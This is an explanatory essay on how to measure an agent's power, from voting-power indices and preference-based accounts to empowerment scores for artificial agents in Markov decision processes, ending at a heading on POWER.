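They illustrate the measure with three voters whose decision is always the median, or middle, of their ideal points. For example, three partners in a shop might each state how many days a week they would like to open, from 1 to 7, and adopt the median. Omar's favourite is 2 and Ruth's is 5. If Clara's favourite is 4, the shop opens four days a week. If her favourite changed to 3, it would open three days, so her power is 1. If her favourite is 7, the shop opens five days a week, and it would still do so if her favourite changed to 6, so her power is 0.

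On this measure, Clara's power changes with her own wishes even when her partners and the rule stay the same. This is odd because when she favours 7, she could still have the shop open on three days if she came to want that. Napel and Widgrén mention an alternative that allows for large changes in what an agent wants. They also suggest averaging over the preferences that everyone might have.

They work out such an average for an agenda setter who makes a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal between 0 and 1 to five voters. The policy stays at 0 unless at least four of them accept. A voter whose ideal is 0.3 will accept anything up to 0.6, since anything higher is further from her ideal than 0 is. The setter therefore gets his own ideal unless it is more than twice the second-lowest of the voters' ideals, in which case he gets twice that number. If all the ideals are random and evenly spread,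 a small shift in the setter's ideal moves the outcome by 0.625 times as much on average, and a shift in any one voter's ideal moves it by 0.15 times as much. The setter's score now depends on which ideals he is assumed to be likely to have, rather than on his actual ideal.

### Does power belong to the rules of the game?

Braham and Holler (2005), in *The Impossibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, a paper that is also a chapter of Braham's dissertation, argued that the whole approach was a mistake. They hold that power belongs to the game form, which consists of

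- the players,
- the actions open to each player,
- the possible outcomes, and
- a function that assigns an outcome to every combination of actions.

Adding the players' preferences turns a game form into a game. Braham and Holler's central claim is that a measure of an agent's power to affect an outcome must not refer to the agent's own preferences about that outcome. They call this a "core theorem" but admit that it isn't formally a theorem.

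Their main argument is that being unwilling to do something is different from being unable to. In their example, Robinson Crusoe has a laptop on his island, on which he can read *Treasure Island* or watch a Wagner opera. He finds Wagner gloomy and always reads, but it would be absurd to conclude that he can't watch the opera. They compare anyone who draws that conclusion to a boy in a Lewis Carroll novel who insists he can't learn any more if he doesn't like to.

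They make an exception for phobias. If Robinson is psychologically incapable of choosing Wagner, then watching the opera is not one of his available actions, and we should remove it from the game form. A Robinson with the phobia therefore has a different game form from a Robinson who is merely bored by Wagner.

The dispute is clearest in a case both sides discuss. A federal government needs the consent of only one of two provinces to pass a law, and it offers the first province it approaches almost nothing in return. The province accepts because it would otherwise get nothing. Braham and Holler's opponents had concluded that the provinces have almost no power. Braham and Holler reply that a province is able to refuse but prefers not to.

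They are right about the first province's own preferences. But if that province refused, the government would go to the second province, which would accept, and the law would pass anyway. Given what the second province wants, the first therefore has no power over whether the law passes, whether or not it is greedy.

In a footnote, Braham and Holler set aside the role of other people's preferences. Their argument therefore shows only that we should ignore the preferences of the agent whose power we are measuring. To show that power depends on the game form alone, they would also need a reason to ignore everyone else's preferences.

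### The reply

Napel and Widgrén (2005), in *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, use this gap by pointing out that an agent can choose only among the outcomes that other people's behaviour leaves open, and that this behaviour depends on what those people want. Robinson is a poor example because he is alone on his island. Their example is a man and a woman on a first date in a restaurant. Whether the man can choose to continue the evening over another glass of wine depends on whether she would like one.

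They also argue that an agent's own preferences matter, because other people respond to them. What Muammar Gaddafi could buy with Libya's oil money depended on what foreign governments thought he wanted to do with imported chemicals and machine parts. When he appeared to change his mind, the United States changed its policy, and he could do more.

This is a good point about what causes power, but a measure of Gaddafi's power doesn't need to refer to his present wishes. Suppose he had secretly lost interest in weapons and wanted chemicals only for fertiliser. Suppliers who still distrusted him would have refused to sell them. Their belief about his wishes limited him, and we can treat that belief as one of his circumstances.

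Anyone measuring power still has to decide whether the other players would notice if the agent's preferences changed. In a study of European lawmaking, Napel and Widgrén let every player reconsider its strategy after one player's preferences changed. This approach suits a public campaign, where the others can see the change. They also describe a version in which the others carry on as before because they don't expect the change.

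Napel and Widgrén's remaining objection concerns phobias. Braham and Holler would remove "arrive by lift" from a claustrophobe's options but keep it for someone who takes the stairs for exercise. Napel and Widgrén reply that strong dislike shades gradually into phobia, so there is no natural place to draw the line. This objection is fair, and Lehrer's red sweets example raises the same difficulty. But difficulty in classifying a few extreme aversions is no reason to let ordinary preferences reduce an agent's power.

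Braham and Holler (2005) continued the argument in *Power and Preferences Again*, a reply in the same issue of the journal. Schmidtchen and Steunenberg (2011) returned to the 1999 index in *On the Possibility of a Preference-based Power Index*.

### Menus

Basteck and Lojkine propose keeping what is right in both positions by varying the preferences of the agent whose power they are measuring and holding everyone else's actual preferences fixed.

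They work with mechanisms, which are rules that turn everyone's stated preferences into an outcome. Write Rᵢ for person i's ranking of the outcomes, R₋ᵢ for the rankings of all the others, and φ for the mechanism. The person's menu is the set

Mᵢ(R₋ᵢ) = { φ(Rᵢ, R₋ᵢ) : Rᵢ is any ranking that i could have }.

The menu depends on other people's preferences, R₋ᵢ, because they limit what the person can get. Her actual ranking does not affect the menu, because the definition covers every ranking she could have.

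In the shop, Clara gets the number she states if it is from 2 to 5. She gets 2 if she states 1, and 5 if she states 6 or 7. Her menu is therefore {2, 3, 4, 5}, whatever she wants. If Ruth moved to 2 as well, the median would be 2 regardless of what Clara stated, and her menu would shrink to {2}. If Clara's favourite were 2, she would then get it without having any power over the outcome, like the slave who enjoys gardening.

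Clara's wishes do affect her partners' menus. The table shows what happens when Omar stays at 2 and Ruth at 5.

| Clara's favourite | Days open | Clara's menu | Omar's menu | Ruth's menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 5 | 2 only |
| 4 | 4 | 2 to 5 | 4 to 5 | 2 to 4 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 to 5 | 5 to 7 | 2 to 7 |

Each partner's menu is the range between the other two partners' favourites, so a partner has more power when the other two disagree more. Ruth has no power when Clara has the same favourite as Omar, and a great deal when Clara wants to open every day.

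Basteck and Lojkine consider only strategy-proof mechanisms, in which nobody can gain by misstating her preferences. That is, for every person i and every false ranking R′ᵢ, person i likes φ(Rᵢ, R₋ᵢ) at least as much as φ(R′ᵢ, R₋ᵢ). The median rule is strategy-proof if each partner likes a number less the further it is from her favourite in either direction. Suppose Clara's favourite is 7 and the result is 5. Overstating her favourite wouldn't change the result, and understating it would either leave the result at 5 or move it further from 7. An average isn't strategy-proof, because she could raise it by overstating her favourite.

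The economist Peter Hammond showed in 1979 that a mechanism is strategy-proof exactly when it always gives each person the best item on her menu, so Clara can be treated as though she were choosing from a list. Strategy-proofness also means that it doesn't matter whether Omar and Ruth notice that Clara has changed her mind. They do best to state their true favourites whatever she states, so noticing would give them no reason to behave differently.

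When people care about different parts of an outcome, Basteck and Lojkine divide a person's influence into her freedom, which is her menu for the part that matters to her, and her power over others, which is her menu for the parts that matter to them. Suppose three flatmates choose among three rooms, a, b and c, in a fixed order, and the second and third both like a best and c least. The first flatmate can have any room, and her choice also decides whether the second gets a or b and whether the third gets b or c.

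When people choose rooms in a fixed order, nobody can ever move another person between more than two rooms, but the person who chooses last never has a choice. A fairer-looking rule, top trading cycles, gives each person a room to start with and lets people swap in circles until nobody wants another trade. Under this rule, everyone has a free choice of all the rooms for some combination of the others' preferences. For other combinations, one person's preferences can determine which of all the rooms someone else gets. Basteck and Lojkine study rules that leave no mutually beneficial swap unmade and under which no group can gain by misstating its preferences together. They prove that with four or more people, no such rule can both give everyone a free choice of all the rooms for some combination of the others' preferences and prevent anyone from ever moving another person between more than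 two rooms.

### Larger menus and better outcomes

The contented slave shows that a person can be satisfied without having any power. But Basteck and Lojkine's main theorem shows that satisfaction and power always go together when we compare whole mechanisms across every combination of preferences.

One mechanism Pareto-dominates another if everyone likes its outcome at least as much for every combination of preferences, and someone likes it strictly more for at least one combination. By the theorem, a strategy-proof mechanism Pareto-dominates another if and only if each person's menu includes their menu under the other mechanism, whatever other people prefer, and someone's menu is strictly larger in at least one case.

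One direction is easy to prove, because a strategy-proof mechanism gives each person the best item on her menu, and adding items to a menu can't make its best item worse.

For the other direction, suppose a new mechanism is at least as good for Clara as an old one in every case, but for some preferences of her partners, her old menu includes an outcome z that her new one lacks. In the case where z is Clara's favourite, the old mechanism gives her z and the new one gives her something she likes less. This contradicts the supposition, so the new menu must contain everything on the old one.

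This argument needs every outcome that matters to a person to be her favourite under at least one of the rankings she could have. Basteck and Lojkine give an example where that fails. A person may prefer a to b or b to a, but she always likes c least. One mechanism gives her whichever of a and b she prefers, and another always gives her c. The first is clearly better for her, even though its menu, {a, b}, doesn't contain the second's menu, {c}.

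They also give a simple pair of mechanisms to which the theorem applies. The first always chooses outcome a, whatever people want. The second chooses b if everyone likes b at least as much as a, and otherwise chooses a, so it never gives anyone a worse outcome than the first. Under the second mechanism, each person's menu is {a, b} when everyone else likes b at least as much as a, and {a} otherwise.

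Many pairs of rules can't be ranked this way, because neither rule's menu always contains the other's. If the shop always opens on four days, Clara's menu is {4}. Her menu under the median rule includes 4 when her partners favour 2 and 5, but not when they favour 1 and 2. Basteck and Lojkine therefore also count the items on a menu. If Clara is equally likely to favour any number from 1 to 7, her chance of getting her favourite is 4/7 with four items on her menu and 1/7 with one. In a yes-or-no vote, a decisive voter has two items on her menu and any other voter has one. Averaging these counts over the ways the others might vote leads to the standard indices of voting power.

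The theorem gives reformers who care only about satisfaction a reason to care about power. Suppose they want an institution to serve people well whatever those people come to want. Then, among strategy-proof mechanisms, any improvement that leaves nobody worse off must enlarge at least one person's menu and shrink nobody's.

### What strategy-proofness leaves out

Few real institutions are strategy-proof. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a voting rule can produce at least three outcomes and people may rank them in any order, the rule is strategy-proof only if one person dictates the result. The theorem doesn't apply to the median rule, because the partners' preferences have a special shape, or to rules for assigning rooms, because each flatmate cares only about her own room.

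Outside these special cases, what people do depends on what they expect others to do. A buyer bargaining over a house will offer more if she thinks the seller is reluctant to sell. Her preferences alone therefore don't determine her offer, and we can't define the seller's menu until we specify what the buyer believes and how she would respond. Sometimes several patterns of behaviour are stable, and the seller could have a different menu in each.

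Basteck and Lojkine hope that others will extend their approach to cases where people adapt to one another, which would let it cover monopoly, for example. Leaving out these cases is a serious omission because much of the power people worry about in politics and business comes from threats, bargains and reputations. The measurer can still vary the agent's preferences and hold everyone else's fixed in such cases, but also needs a theory of how the others would react.

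### When everyone gives way

Tarsney raises a different problem, using the example of a group ordering a pizza. Everyone defers to anyone who speaks up, so each person counts as all-powerful. That seems wrong, because easy-going friends don't look like dictators.

Basteck and Lojkine's proposal leads to the same conclusion. Suppose that none of the friends cares which pizza they get, but that anyone who did care would get her choice, and that if several cared, the oldest of them would get hers. This rule is strategy-proof because nobody gains by inventing or hiding a preference. Since all the others are indifferent, each friend's menu is every pizza the restaurant makes.

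Any one of the friends could have anchovies tonight just by asking. They couldn't all have their way if they asked for different pizzas, but this is consistent with the verdict because each menu assumes that the others stay silent. Power isn't a fixed quantity that the friends have to share, but the menus don't show that they could all use their power at once.

A dictator's menu contains every outcome no matter what anyone else wants, whereas the friends' menus could shrink if the others' preferences changed. If the oldest friend developed a passion for mushrooms, everybody else's menu would contain only mushroom pizza. We can see this difference by calculating each person's menu for the preferences the others actually have, and again for other preferences they might have.

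Which of these calculations matters more depends on why we are asking. Suppose the slave's master dies and the new owner, who is fond of him, will grant any request. The slave now has more options, since he could move to the next town if he wanted to, and a friend helping him plan the coming month should take that into account. But he would lose those new options if the owner's mood changed. Braham notes that for Philip Pettit, a philosopher in the republican tradition, freedom requires that the absence of interference be robust. A reformer who shares that concern should vary the owner's preferences as well as the slave's, and would then find that the slave has no secure power to leave.

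## How much power has an agent whose contribution is one of many?

Three directors vote on whether to sell their company's warehouse. A majority decides, and all three vote yes. If any one of them had wanted to keep the warehouse and voted no, the sale would still have gone through by two votes to one. Each director's menu therefore had only one item, the sale, and by the two-part definition none of them had power over it, even though their votes alone decided the matter.

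Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when its causes were more than enough to produce it. *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* (Abizadeh, 2025) describes three assassins who push a car over a cliff with their victim tied up inside. No assassin could move the car alone, but any two could, and all three push. Each assassin can truthfully say that the victim would have died even if he had not pushed, but it would be absurd to conclude that none of them helped to kill the victim.

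Arash Abizadeh, a political theorist at McGill University, explains the assassins' part in the killing with a test that legal theorists developed for causation. An action contributes to an outcome if it belongs to some set of actual conditions that is sufficient for the outcome but would not be sufficient without that action. The first assassin's push passes the test because his push and the second's were together enough to move the car, while the second's alone was not. A director's yes vote passes in the same way, since it forms a majority with either colleague's yes vote.

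An agent can also secure an outcome without contributing to it. Abizadeh imagines a farmer who needs rain and has a machine that can produce it but can't prevent it. She intends to switch the machine on if the day stays dry, but it rains and she leaves it off. She had no power over whether it rained that day, because it would have rained whatever she wanted, but she had made sure that it would rain. This assurance is worth something to her even on wet days, although it meets only half of the two-part definition.

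### Counting the votes that would change the result

A director who could not change this vote might be able to change the next one. The usual measure of her voting power is therefore how often her vote would decide the outcome, across all the ways her colleagues might vote. Lionel Penrose proposed such a measure in 1946, and John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965.

Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, gives the formula. Let S be any set of voters other than i, and let v(S) be 1 if a proposal passes when exactly the members of S vote yes, and 0 if it fails. With n voters, the Penrose-Banzhaf measure of voter i's power is

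PBᵢ = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every such set S. The term in brackets is 1 when i's vote would change the result and 0 when it would not. A director's two colleagues can vote in four ways, and she is decisive in the two where they disagree, so her power is 1/2.

This number is the probability that she is decisive if each colleague is equally likely to vote yes or no and the two vote independently. Napel shows that, under the same assumptions, a voter's chance of being on the winning side is 1/2 + PBᵢ/2, so each director gets her way three times in four. Someone who was never decisive would still get her way half the time, which is luck in Barry's sense.

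Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published a different index in 1954. It treats the n voters as joining the yes side one at a time. The pivotal voter is the one whose arrival first gives that side enough votes to win. The Shapley-Shubik index of voter i is the proportion of the n! possible orders in which i is pivotal. Since every order has exactly one pivotal voter, the voters' scores add up to 1.

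Napel gives a political reason for considering the order in which voters come to support a proposal. If the keenest supporters join first, the pivotal voter is the least keen of those whose support the proposal needs, so its backers will offer her the most concessions. The Penrose-Banzhaf measure suits proposals that nobody can amend, while the Shapley-Shubik index suits proposals whose details are still open.

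The Shapley-Shubik index can also be read as a probability. Suppose every voter has the same probability p of voting yes, but p varies from one proposal to the next and is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. Some proposals then appeal to nearly everyone and others to hardly anyone, so close votes are rarer than they would be if everyone tossed a coin. A director is decisive when her two colleagues disagree, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). This averages 1/3, which is her Shapley-Shubik index, compared with a Penrose-Banzhaf score of 1/2.

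In a large electorate, a voter's probability of being decisive depends heavily on which assumptions are used. In a simple majority vote among 1,000,001 people, it is about 1 in 1,250 under the Penrose-Banzhaf assumptions and 1 in 1,000,001 under the Shapley-Shubik assumptions.

The choice of assumptions also matters for designing councils in which each country has one delegate. On Penrose's assumptions, a citizen's chance of deciding her own country's position falls with the square root of its population. To give all citizens equal influence, a country with a hundred times the population of another needs a delegate with ten times the power. Napel reports that the larger country's delegate should instead have about a hundred times the power when decisions lie along a scale, such as the size of a budget, and citizens of the same country tend to want similar things.

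### A vote with weights of 50, 49 and 1

Suppose shareholders A, B and C hold 50, 49 and 1 of a company's votes, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. A can pass it with either B or C, but B and C have only 50 votes between them, so they can't pass it without A.

A is decisive unless B and C both vote no, which happens in one of the four ways they can vote. Her Penrose-Banzhaf score is therefore 3/4. B and C are each decisive only when A votes yes and the other votes no, so each scores 1/4.

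The Shapley-Shubik index uses all six orders in which the three can join. If A comes second or third, she is pivotal, because whoever came before her could not win without her. If she comes first, the next person to join is pivotal. A is therefore pivotal in four of the six orders, and B and C in one each, so their scores are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

B has no more power than C on either measure, despite having 49 times as many votes, because A needs only one partner and either will do. Abizadeh's *How Much Power Does a Voter Have?* obtains the same Penrose-Banzhaf scores for a rule without weights that requires yes votes from the first party and at least one other.

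If B bought C's single share, he would have 50 votes and could block anything A proposed. His Penrose-Banzhaf score would double to 1/2, and A's would fall to 1/2. Anyone measuring power by shares would miss this, since B's holding would grow by only about 2 per cent.

### Giving credit for a partial contribution

Both measures count only the cases in which a voter is decisive. In *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates*, Abizadeh and Vetta (2021) object that this treats each director in the 3–0 vote as having exercised no power. They propose crediting partial efficacy, meaning a contribution to the outcome that was not decisive.

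Their measure uses what they call the loyal children of a configuration of votes. These are the configurations in which one fewer person votes for the winning side and the result stays the same. Voter i's efficacy score αᵢ(S) in a configuration S is

- 1 if i is decisive in S,
- 0 if i voted for the losing side, and
- otherwise, the average of i's scores in the loyal children of S.

The definition is recursive because a score in one configuration can depend on scores in others, whose scores may depend on others again. It always comes to an end, because each step removes a vote from the winning side. If P(S) is the probability of configuration S, the voter's power is

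RMᵢ = Σ P(S) × αᵢ(S),

summed over all configurations. To measure the power that comes from the rules alone, Abizadeh and Vetta treat all 2ⁿ configurations as equally likely.

The 3–0 vote has three loyal children, in each of which a different director has switched to no and the sale passes by 2–1. A given director is decisive in two of them and on the losing side in the third, so her score for the 3–0 vote is (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 2/3. She has the same score when all three vote no. Of the other six configurations, she is decisive in four and loses in two. Her power is therefore

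(2/3 + 2/3 + 4)/8 = 2/3.

Abizadeh and Vetta also describe the efficacy score using a random walk. The walk starts from the votes as cast. Members of the winning side then defect one at a time, each chosen at random from those whose defection would leave the result unchanged, until any further defection would change it. A voter's score is the probability that the walk reaches a configuration in which she is decisive. In the 3–0 vote, the walk stops after one defection, so each voter's score is 2/3, the probability that someone else defects.

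For the shareholders, the calculation gives 5/6 to A and 17/48 to each of the others. When all three vote yes, B isn't decisive, because A and C could pass the proposal without him. The random defector must be B or C, because the proposal would fail if A defected. B becomes decisive only if C defects, so his score is 1/2. If A and B vote no and C votes yes, B is on the winning side but scores 0, because A's no vote alone defeats the proposal. So the measure doesn't give credit to everyone on the winning side, whereas a count of successes would give credit to Dahl's chameleon.

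| | A (50 votes) | B (49 votes) | C (1 vote) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penrose-Banzhaf | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Shapley-Shubik | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Recursive measure | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Abizadeh and Vetta prove that their measure of power under the rules alone satisfies six sets of postulates that they think any reasonable measure should satisfy:

- Iso-invariance: if two rules differ only in the names of the voters, voters in the same position have the same power.
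- Dummy: a voter has no power if and only if she is never decisive, and adding such a voter changes nobody else's power.
- Dominance: if one voter could replace another in any winning coalition, she has at least as much power, and she has more if the other could not always replace her.
- Donation: a voter who receives some of another's votes doesn't lose power, and one who receives all of them ends up with at least as much power as either had before.
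- Minimum-power bloc: two voters who merge have at least as much power as the stronger of them had.
- Quarrel: if two voters can no longer achieve anything by voting together that they couldn't achieve separately, neither gains power.

*The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (Abizadeh and Vetta, 2022) adds five postulates about voters who can veto a proposal, as A can. The recursive measure satisfies all five, while the Penrose-Banzhaf measure fails four and the Shapley-Shubik index fails two. The published version of the original paper (Abizadeh and Vetta, 2024) also derives the recursive measure from axioms.

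These results show that the recursive measure is coherent, but its proposers also wrote the blocker postulates, and a critic could dispute some of those postulates. Abizadeh and Vetta accept that postulates can only rule out bad measures, and that choosing among the rest requires an argument about what voting power is. Their argument relies on the claim that someone can exercise power over an outcome without being decisive.

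That claim is convincing when we are assigning credit or blame. A director can't escape responsibility for the sale by pointing out that her colleagues outnumbered her. But a tenant of the warehouse who is considering lobbying one director needs to know whether changing her mind would stop the sale. It wouldn't, so a score of 2/3 would mislead him.

The recursive measure can also depend on what the agent wants. Whether a director is decisive depends only on how her colleagues vote, but her efficacy, as Abizadeh and Vetta point out, also depends on her own vote. If her colleagues both vote yes, she scores 2/3 for voting yes and 0 for voting no. This isn't a problem when every configuration is equally likely, because both of her votes then get equal weight. But if P(S) reflects how people are actually likely to vote, a director who agrees with her colleagues scores higher than one who disagrees,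 even though neither could change the result. To ignore the agent's wishes, a measure has to score each of her possible votes separately.

### Power with others

Abizadeh uses partial efficacy to support a wider account of power. *The Grammar of Social Power* (Abizadeh, 2023) contrasts two traditions, both of which he finds in Thomas Hobbes. In 1640 Hobbes described power as the excess of one man's power over another's. By 1651 he described it as a person's present means of obtaining some future good. The tradition of the earlier definition, in which Abizadeh places Dahl and Michel Foucault, treats power as a relation between people. The tradition of the later one, which includes Morriss, treats it as a relation between a person and outcomes.

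Abizadeh sides with Morriss. He thinks many writers have reduced social power to power over other people because they assumed, like Max Weber, that social power must include the ability to overcome resistance. Hannah Arendt drew attention to the opposite case, in which people can do something because others help them. Abizadeh combines the two by defining an agent's social power, within a given social structure, as her capacity to bring about outcomes with the assistance of some agents (if any) and despite the resistance of others (if any).

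In the 3–0 vote, each director has two helpers and no opponents. If one had voted no, the other two would each have had one helper and one opponent. None of them controls her colleagues, so each has power with the others but no power over them. Abizadeh says that people can have power with others through joint intentional action, strategic coordination or nonstrategic coordination, so the directors need not have planned the vote together.

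An agent who has power with others can also have power over someone. Suppose three banks each threaten to call in a shopkeeper's loan unless he sells his shop, and any two threats would be enough to make him sell. On Dahl's formula, no bank's threat gives it power over him, because he would have sold without that threat. Yet he sells because of the threats. Abizadeh argues that Dahl's phrase "would not otherwise do" hides this shared power over people.

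In *Partners and Patients*, Kolodny (2023) objects that Abizadeh's definition makes all of an agent's power social. If the groups who assist and resist the agent can both be empty, Robinson Crusoe has social power to open his laptop on a deserted island. Kolodny proposes instead to define an agent's social power, without mentioning resistance, as her capacity to bring about an outcome with the assistance of some people, thereby affecting others, whom he calls patients.

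Kolodny's definition seems to capture better what makes power social. Someone who can poison a sleeping man without help meets no resistance, so Abizadeh's definition does not distinguish him from Crusoe. Kolodny's does, because the poisoning would affect another person. But anyone measuring power still has to consider resistance, even if it isn't part of the definition. Two governments may both be able to raise a tax that affects the same people, but only one may still be able to if those people go on strike.

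### Does belonging to a permanent minority reduce a person's power?

Abizadeh's most controversial claim is that there is power in numbers. In *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, he argues that members of persistent minorities have less power than other citizens even when every vote counts equally. Political equality may therefore require institutions that limit majority rule, such as federalism.

*Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?* (Ingham and Kolodny, 2023) tests the claim with an example. A country has 2,000,001 white voters and 1,000,000 black voters, and it decides by majority vote whether to maintain white supremacy. Every white voter always votes yes, and every black voter always votes no. The black voters clearly have a complaint, but does each of them have less voting power than a white voter?

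No measure based on the rules alone can show that members of a permanent minority have less power than other voters. The Penrose-Banzhaf measure gives every voter the same score because it ignores the pattern of preferences that creates the minority. The recursive measure also gives everyone the same score if it treats all configurations as equally likely. Abizadeh therefore needs a measure that accounts for how people are actually likely to vote.

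Sean Ingham and Kolodny argue that the difference doesn't appear even then. Nobody is ever decisive, so everyone's chance of being decisive is zero. On the recursive measure, a white voter's yes has an efficacy of about 0.75. A black voter who voted yes would add one more vote to a majority that is already larger than it needs to be, and her efficacy would be lower by less than one part in a million. A no vote would have no efficacy for either voter. The white voters score higher only if we count the votes that people actually cast, and then we are measuring the effect of what they want.

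Abizadeh could reply that if a white voter had opposed white supremacy, other white voters would have opposed it too, because the same social conditions shape all their opinions. The voter would then still have been in the majority. This reply relies on backtracking, since the past would have to be different as well as the voter's wish.

Ingham and Kolodny reject backtracking for measuring power. Suppose a man prays for rain exactly when the forecast predicts it. By backtracking, if he had prayed on a dry day, it would have been because the forecast was for rain, and so it would have rained. But he has no power over the weather. In another example, a boss threatens to sack anyone who votes for a union, and nobody does. If one worker had voted for it, perhaps that would have been because the boss had never made the threat, in which case everyone would have voted for it and the union would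 have won. But this doesn't show that she has the power to bring in the union with her colleagues.

They also show that a member of a minority can have more power than a member of the majority. In a group of five, voters 4 and 5 always oppose voter 1. Voters 2 and 3 side with her three times in ten and otherwise oppose her, so she usually loses. Suppose she favours the current proposal. The table gives the expected efficacy of each vote she and voter 5 could cast, holding everyone else's behaviour fixed.

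| | Voting yes | Voting no |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| Voter 5 | 0.225 | 0.525 |

Voter 1 does better whichever way she votes. When voters 2 and 3 support the proposal, the other four split evenly and she decides the result. Voter 5 usually wins but is never decisive. When he wins, his side has a vote to spare, and when he loses, switching sides would only enlarge the winning majority. Ingham and Kolodny show that this kind of result doesn't depend on the exact efficacy scores, as long as a voter's efficacy falls as the winning side grows.

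Abizadeh might say that voting power should not depend on the circumstances of one particular vote. Ingham and Kolodny agree that a measure can ignore those circumstances. But we can build such a measure without backtracking, by calculating a voter's power in each situation she might face and averaging the results. If acting with many others gives her no extra power in any situation, it gives her none on average.

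Backtracking would also find a lack of power in minorities that Abizadeh means to exclude. He does not think that democracies must compensate Bolsheviks for always losing, so he defines persistent minorities by their place in the social structure, such as their race or language. But suppose one group always votes as the Bolshevik party tells it to, and a larger group always votes the other way. If a loyal Bolshevik had voted differently, the party would have changed its line, so her opponents would have switched sides too and she would still have lost. Backtracking therefore implies that she, like a member of a persistent minority, has less power than her opponents.

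These objections seem to refute the claim about individuals. A white voter who came to oppose white supremacy would be outvoted like everyone else on his new side. While he supports it, he gets what he wants because others want it too, and on Barry's account this is luck.

The black voters' complaint doesn't depend on the claim, though. Ingham and Kolodny suggest that they may object to losing every time, or to the oppressive policies that result. They also suggest that the inequality of power may be between the groups. White supremacy would have ended if all the white voters had voted no, but the black voters couldn't have ended it however they voted. We get the same result when we apply the two-part definition to each group as a whole.

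Like the white voters, any 2,000,001 voters picked at random from the register could determine the result if they all voted the same way. But the white voters do vote the same way, whereas a random group almost certainly would not. So although we can measure a group's power without assuming which outcome it wants, we need to know something about its members' preferences to see whether they are likely to use that power together.

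## How can power be scored when actions play out over time and by chance?

Directors vote once, and their votes fully determine the result under the company's rules. But a captain who wants to reach an island has to set a course every day, and the wind may take her somewhere else. Her menu is hard to write down because no single choice guarantees an outcome and each choice affects what she can choose the next day. Researchers who study artificial agents have developed two well-known scores for situations like hers, empowerment and POWER.

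Both scores rely on a simple model, the Markov decision process. It consists of

- states, which are the situations the agent can be in, such as the boat's position and the day's weather;
- actions, such as the courses the captain can set; and
- for each state and action, the probability of every possible next state.

A policy assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. A reward function R represents what the agent wants by giving each state a number. Later rewards usually count for less. At a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as the same reward now. At γ = 0.9, a reward three steps away counts about 0.73 times as much.

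The states, actions and probabilities don't depend on R, so they work like a game form for a single player. The probabilities include the effects of other people's behaviour, so the model holds that behaviour fixed, as the two-part definition does. For example, if a harbourmaster turns away half the boats that ask for a berth, a request succeeds with probability 1/2.

### Empowerment

*Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) draws on information theory to measure control without needing a new utility function for every case. A friend on shore, for example, might see only where the captain's boat is tomorrow and try to work out which course she set today. The friend learns nothing if the current carries the boat to the same cove whatever she does, but can identify the course if each one leads to a different cove. Mutual information measures how much the friend learns on average, in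 bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers.

Let A be the action, S′ the next state and p(a) the probability that the agent takes action a. The empowerment of state s is

max I(A; S′), taken over all possible choices of p(a), where

I(A; S′) = Σ p(a) P(s′ | s, a) log₂ [P(s′ | s, a) / P(s′ | s)].

The sum covers every action a and next state s′, and P(s′ | s) is the overall probability of s′ given how often the agent takes each action. Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity, because the same formula gives the most information a noisy telephone line can carry. To look further ahead, A becomes a sequence of actions and S′ the state at the end of it.

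An agent has zero bits of empowerment if its actions change nothing, and log₂ N bits if it can reliably reach any of N different states. The captain with eight coves to choose from has 3 bits. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes empowerment as a measure of possibility rather than reward, and proposes measuring it per joule of energy.

In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, Jung, Polani and Stone (2012) explain why the formula takes a maximum instead of assuming that every action is equally likely. Suppose an agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If the agent picked at random, its action would carry only 0.08 bits of information about the next state. But the agent can choose freely between the two states, so the maximum correctly gives 1 bit, which is reached when the agent uses the last action half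 the time.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) stress in *Empowerment – an Introduction* that the action probabilities that achieve the maximum don't describe how the agent behaves, so the score doesn't depend on what the agent wants. If the captain always sails east because she loves the east, the other courses she could set still count toward her score.

*Active Inference* (2026) departs from this by holding that an agent's empowerment shrinks once the agent pursues an objective, because it has fewer ways of acting left. On that view Crusoe would lose power by disliking Wagner, which is the mistake Braham and Holler warned against. More usefully, the paper distinguishes objective empowerment, which uses the true probabilities, from subjective empowerment, which uses the probabilities the agent believes in. The tenant who has never heard of the form that would stop the demolition has objective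 but not subjective empowerment over his building's future.

In the original definition, S′ is what the agent's sensors register, so influence that the agent cannot perceive doesn't count. This makes sense for a robot that has to learn from the effects of its actions, but a measure of power should instead define S′ as the state of the world, because an agent can have effects it never perceives. For example, a woman who posts an anonymous letter may bring down a minister without ever hearing about it.

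Empowerment can also depend on the number of steps considered. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, gives an environment in which it keeps changing depending on whether that number is odd or even, so it never settles on a value as the number grows. He also shows that looking only at the final state can hide a difference in control. Suppose two walkers each have two possible inns for tonight and two for tomorrow. The first can choose any combination, but the second's choice tonight determines where she sleeps tomorrow. Both have 1 bit of empowerment over tonight and 1 bit over tomorrow, although the first has more control over her trip because she can choose among four combinations rather than two.

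Turner accepts that one could repair this by looking at the whole path. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, do so with the formula

max Σ I(A₁, …, Aₜ; Sₜ | S₀, …, Sₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over the steps t, and each action may depend on everything that has happened so far. The first walker then has 2 bits and the second has 1.

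### POWER

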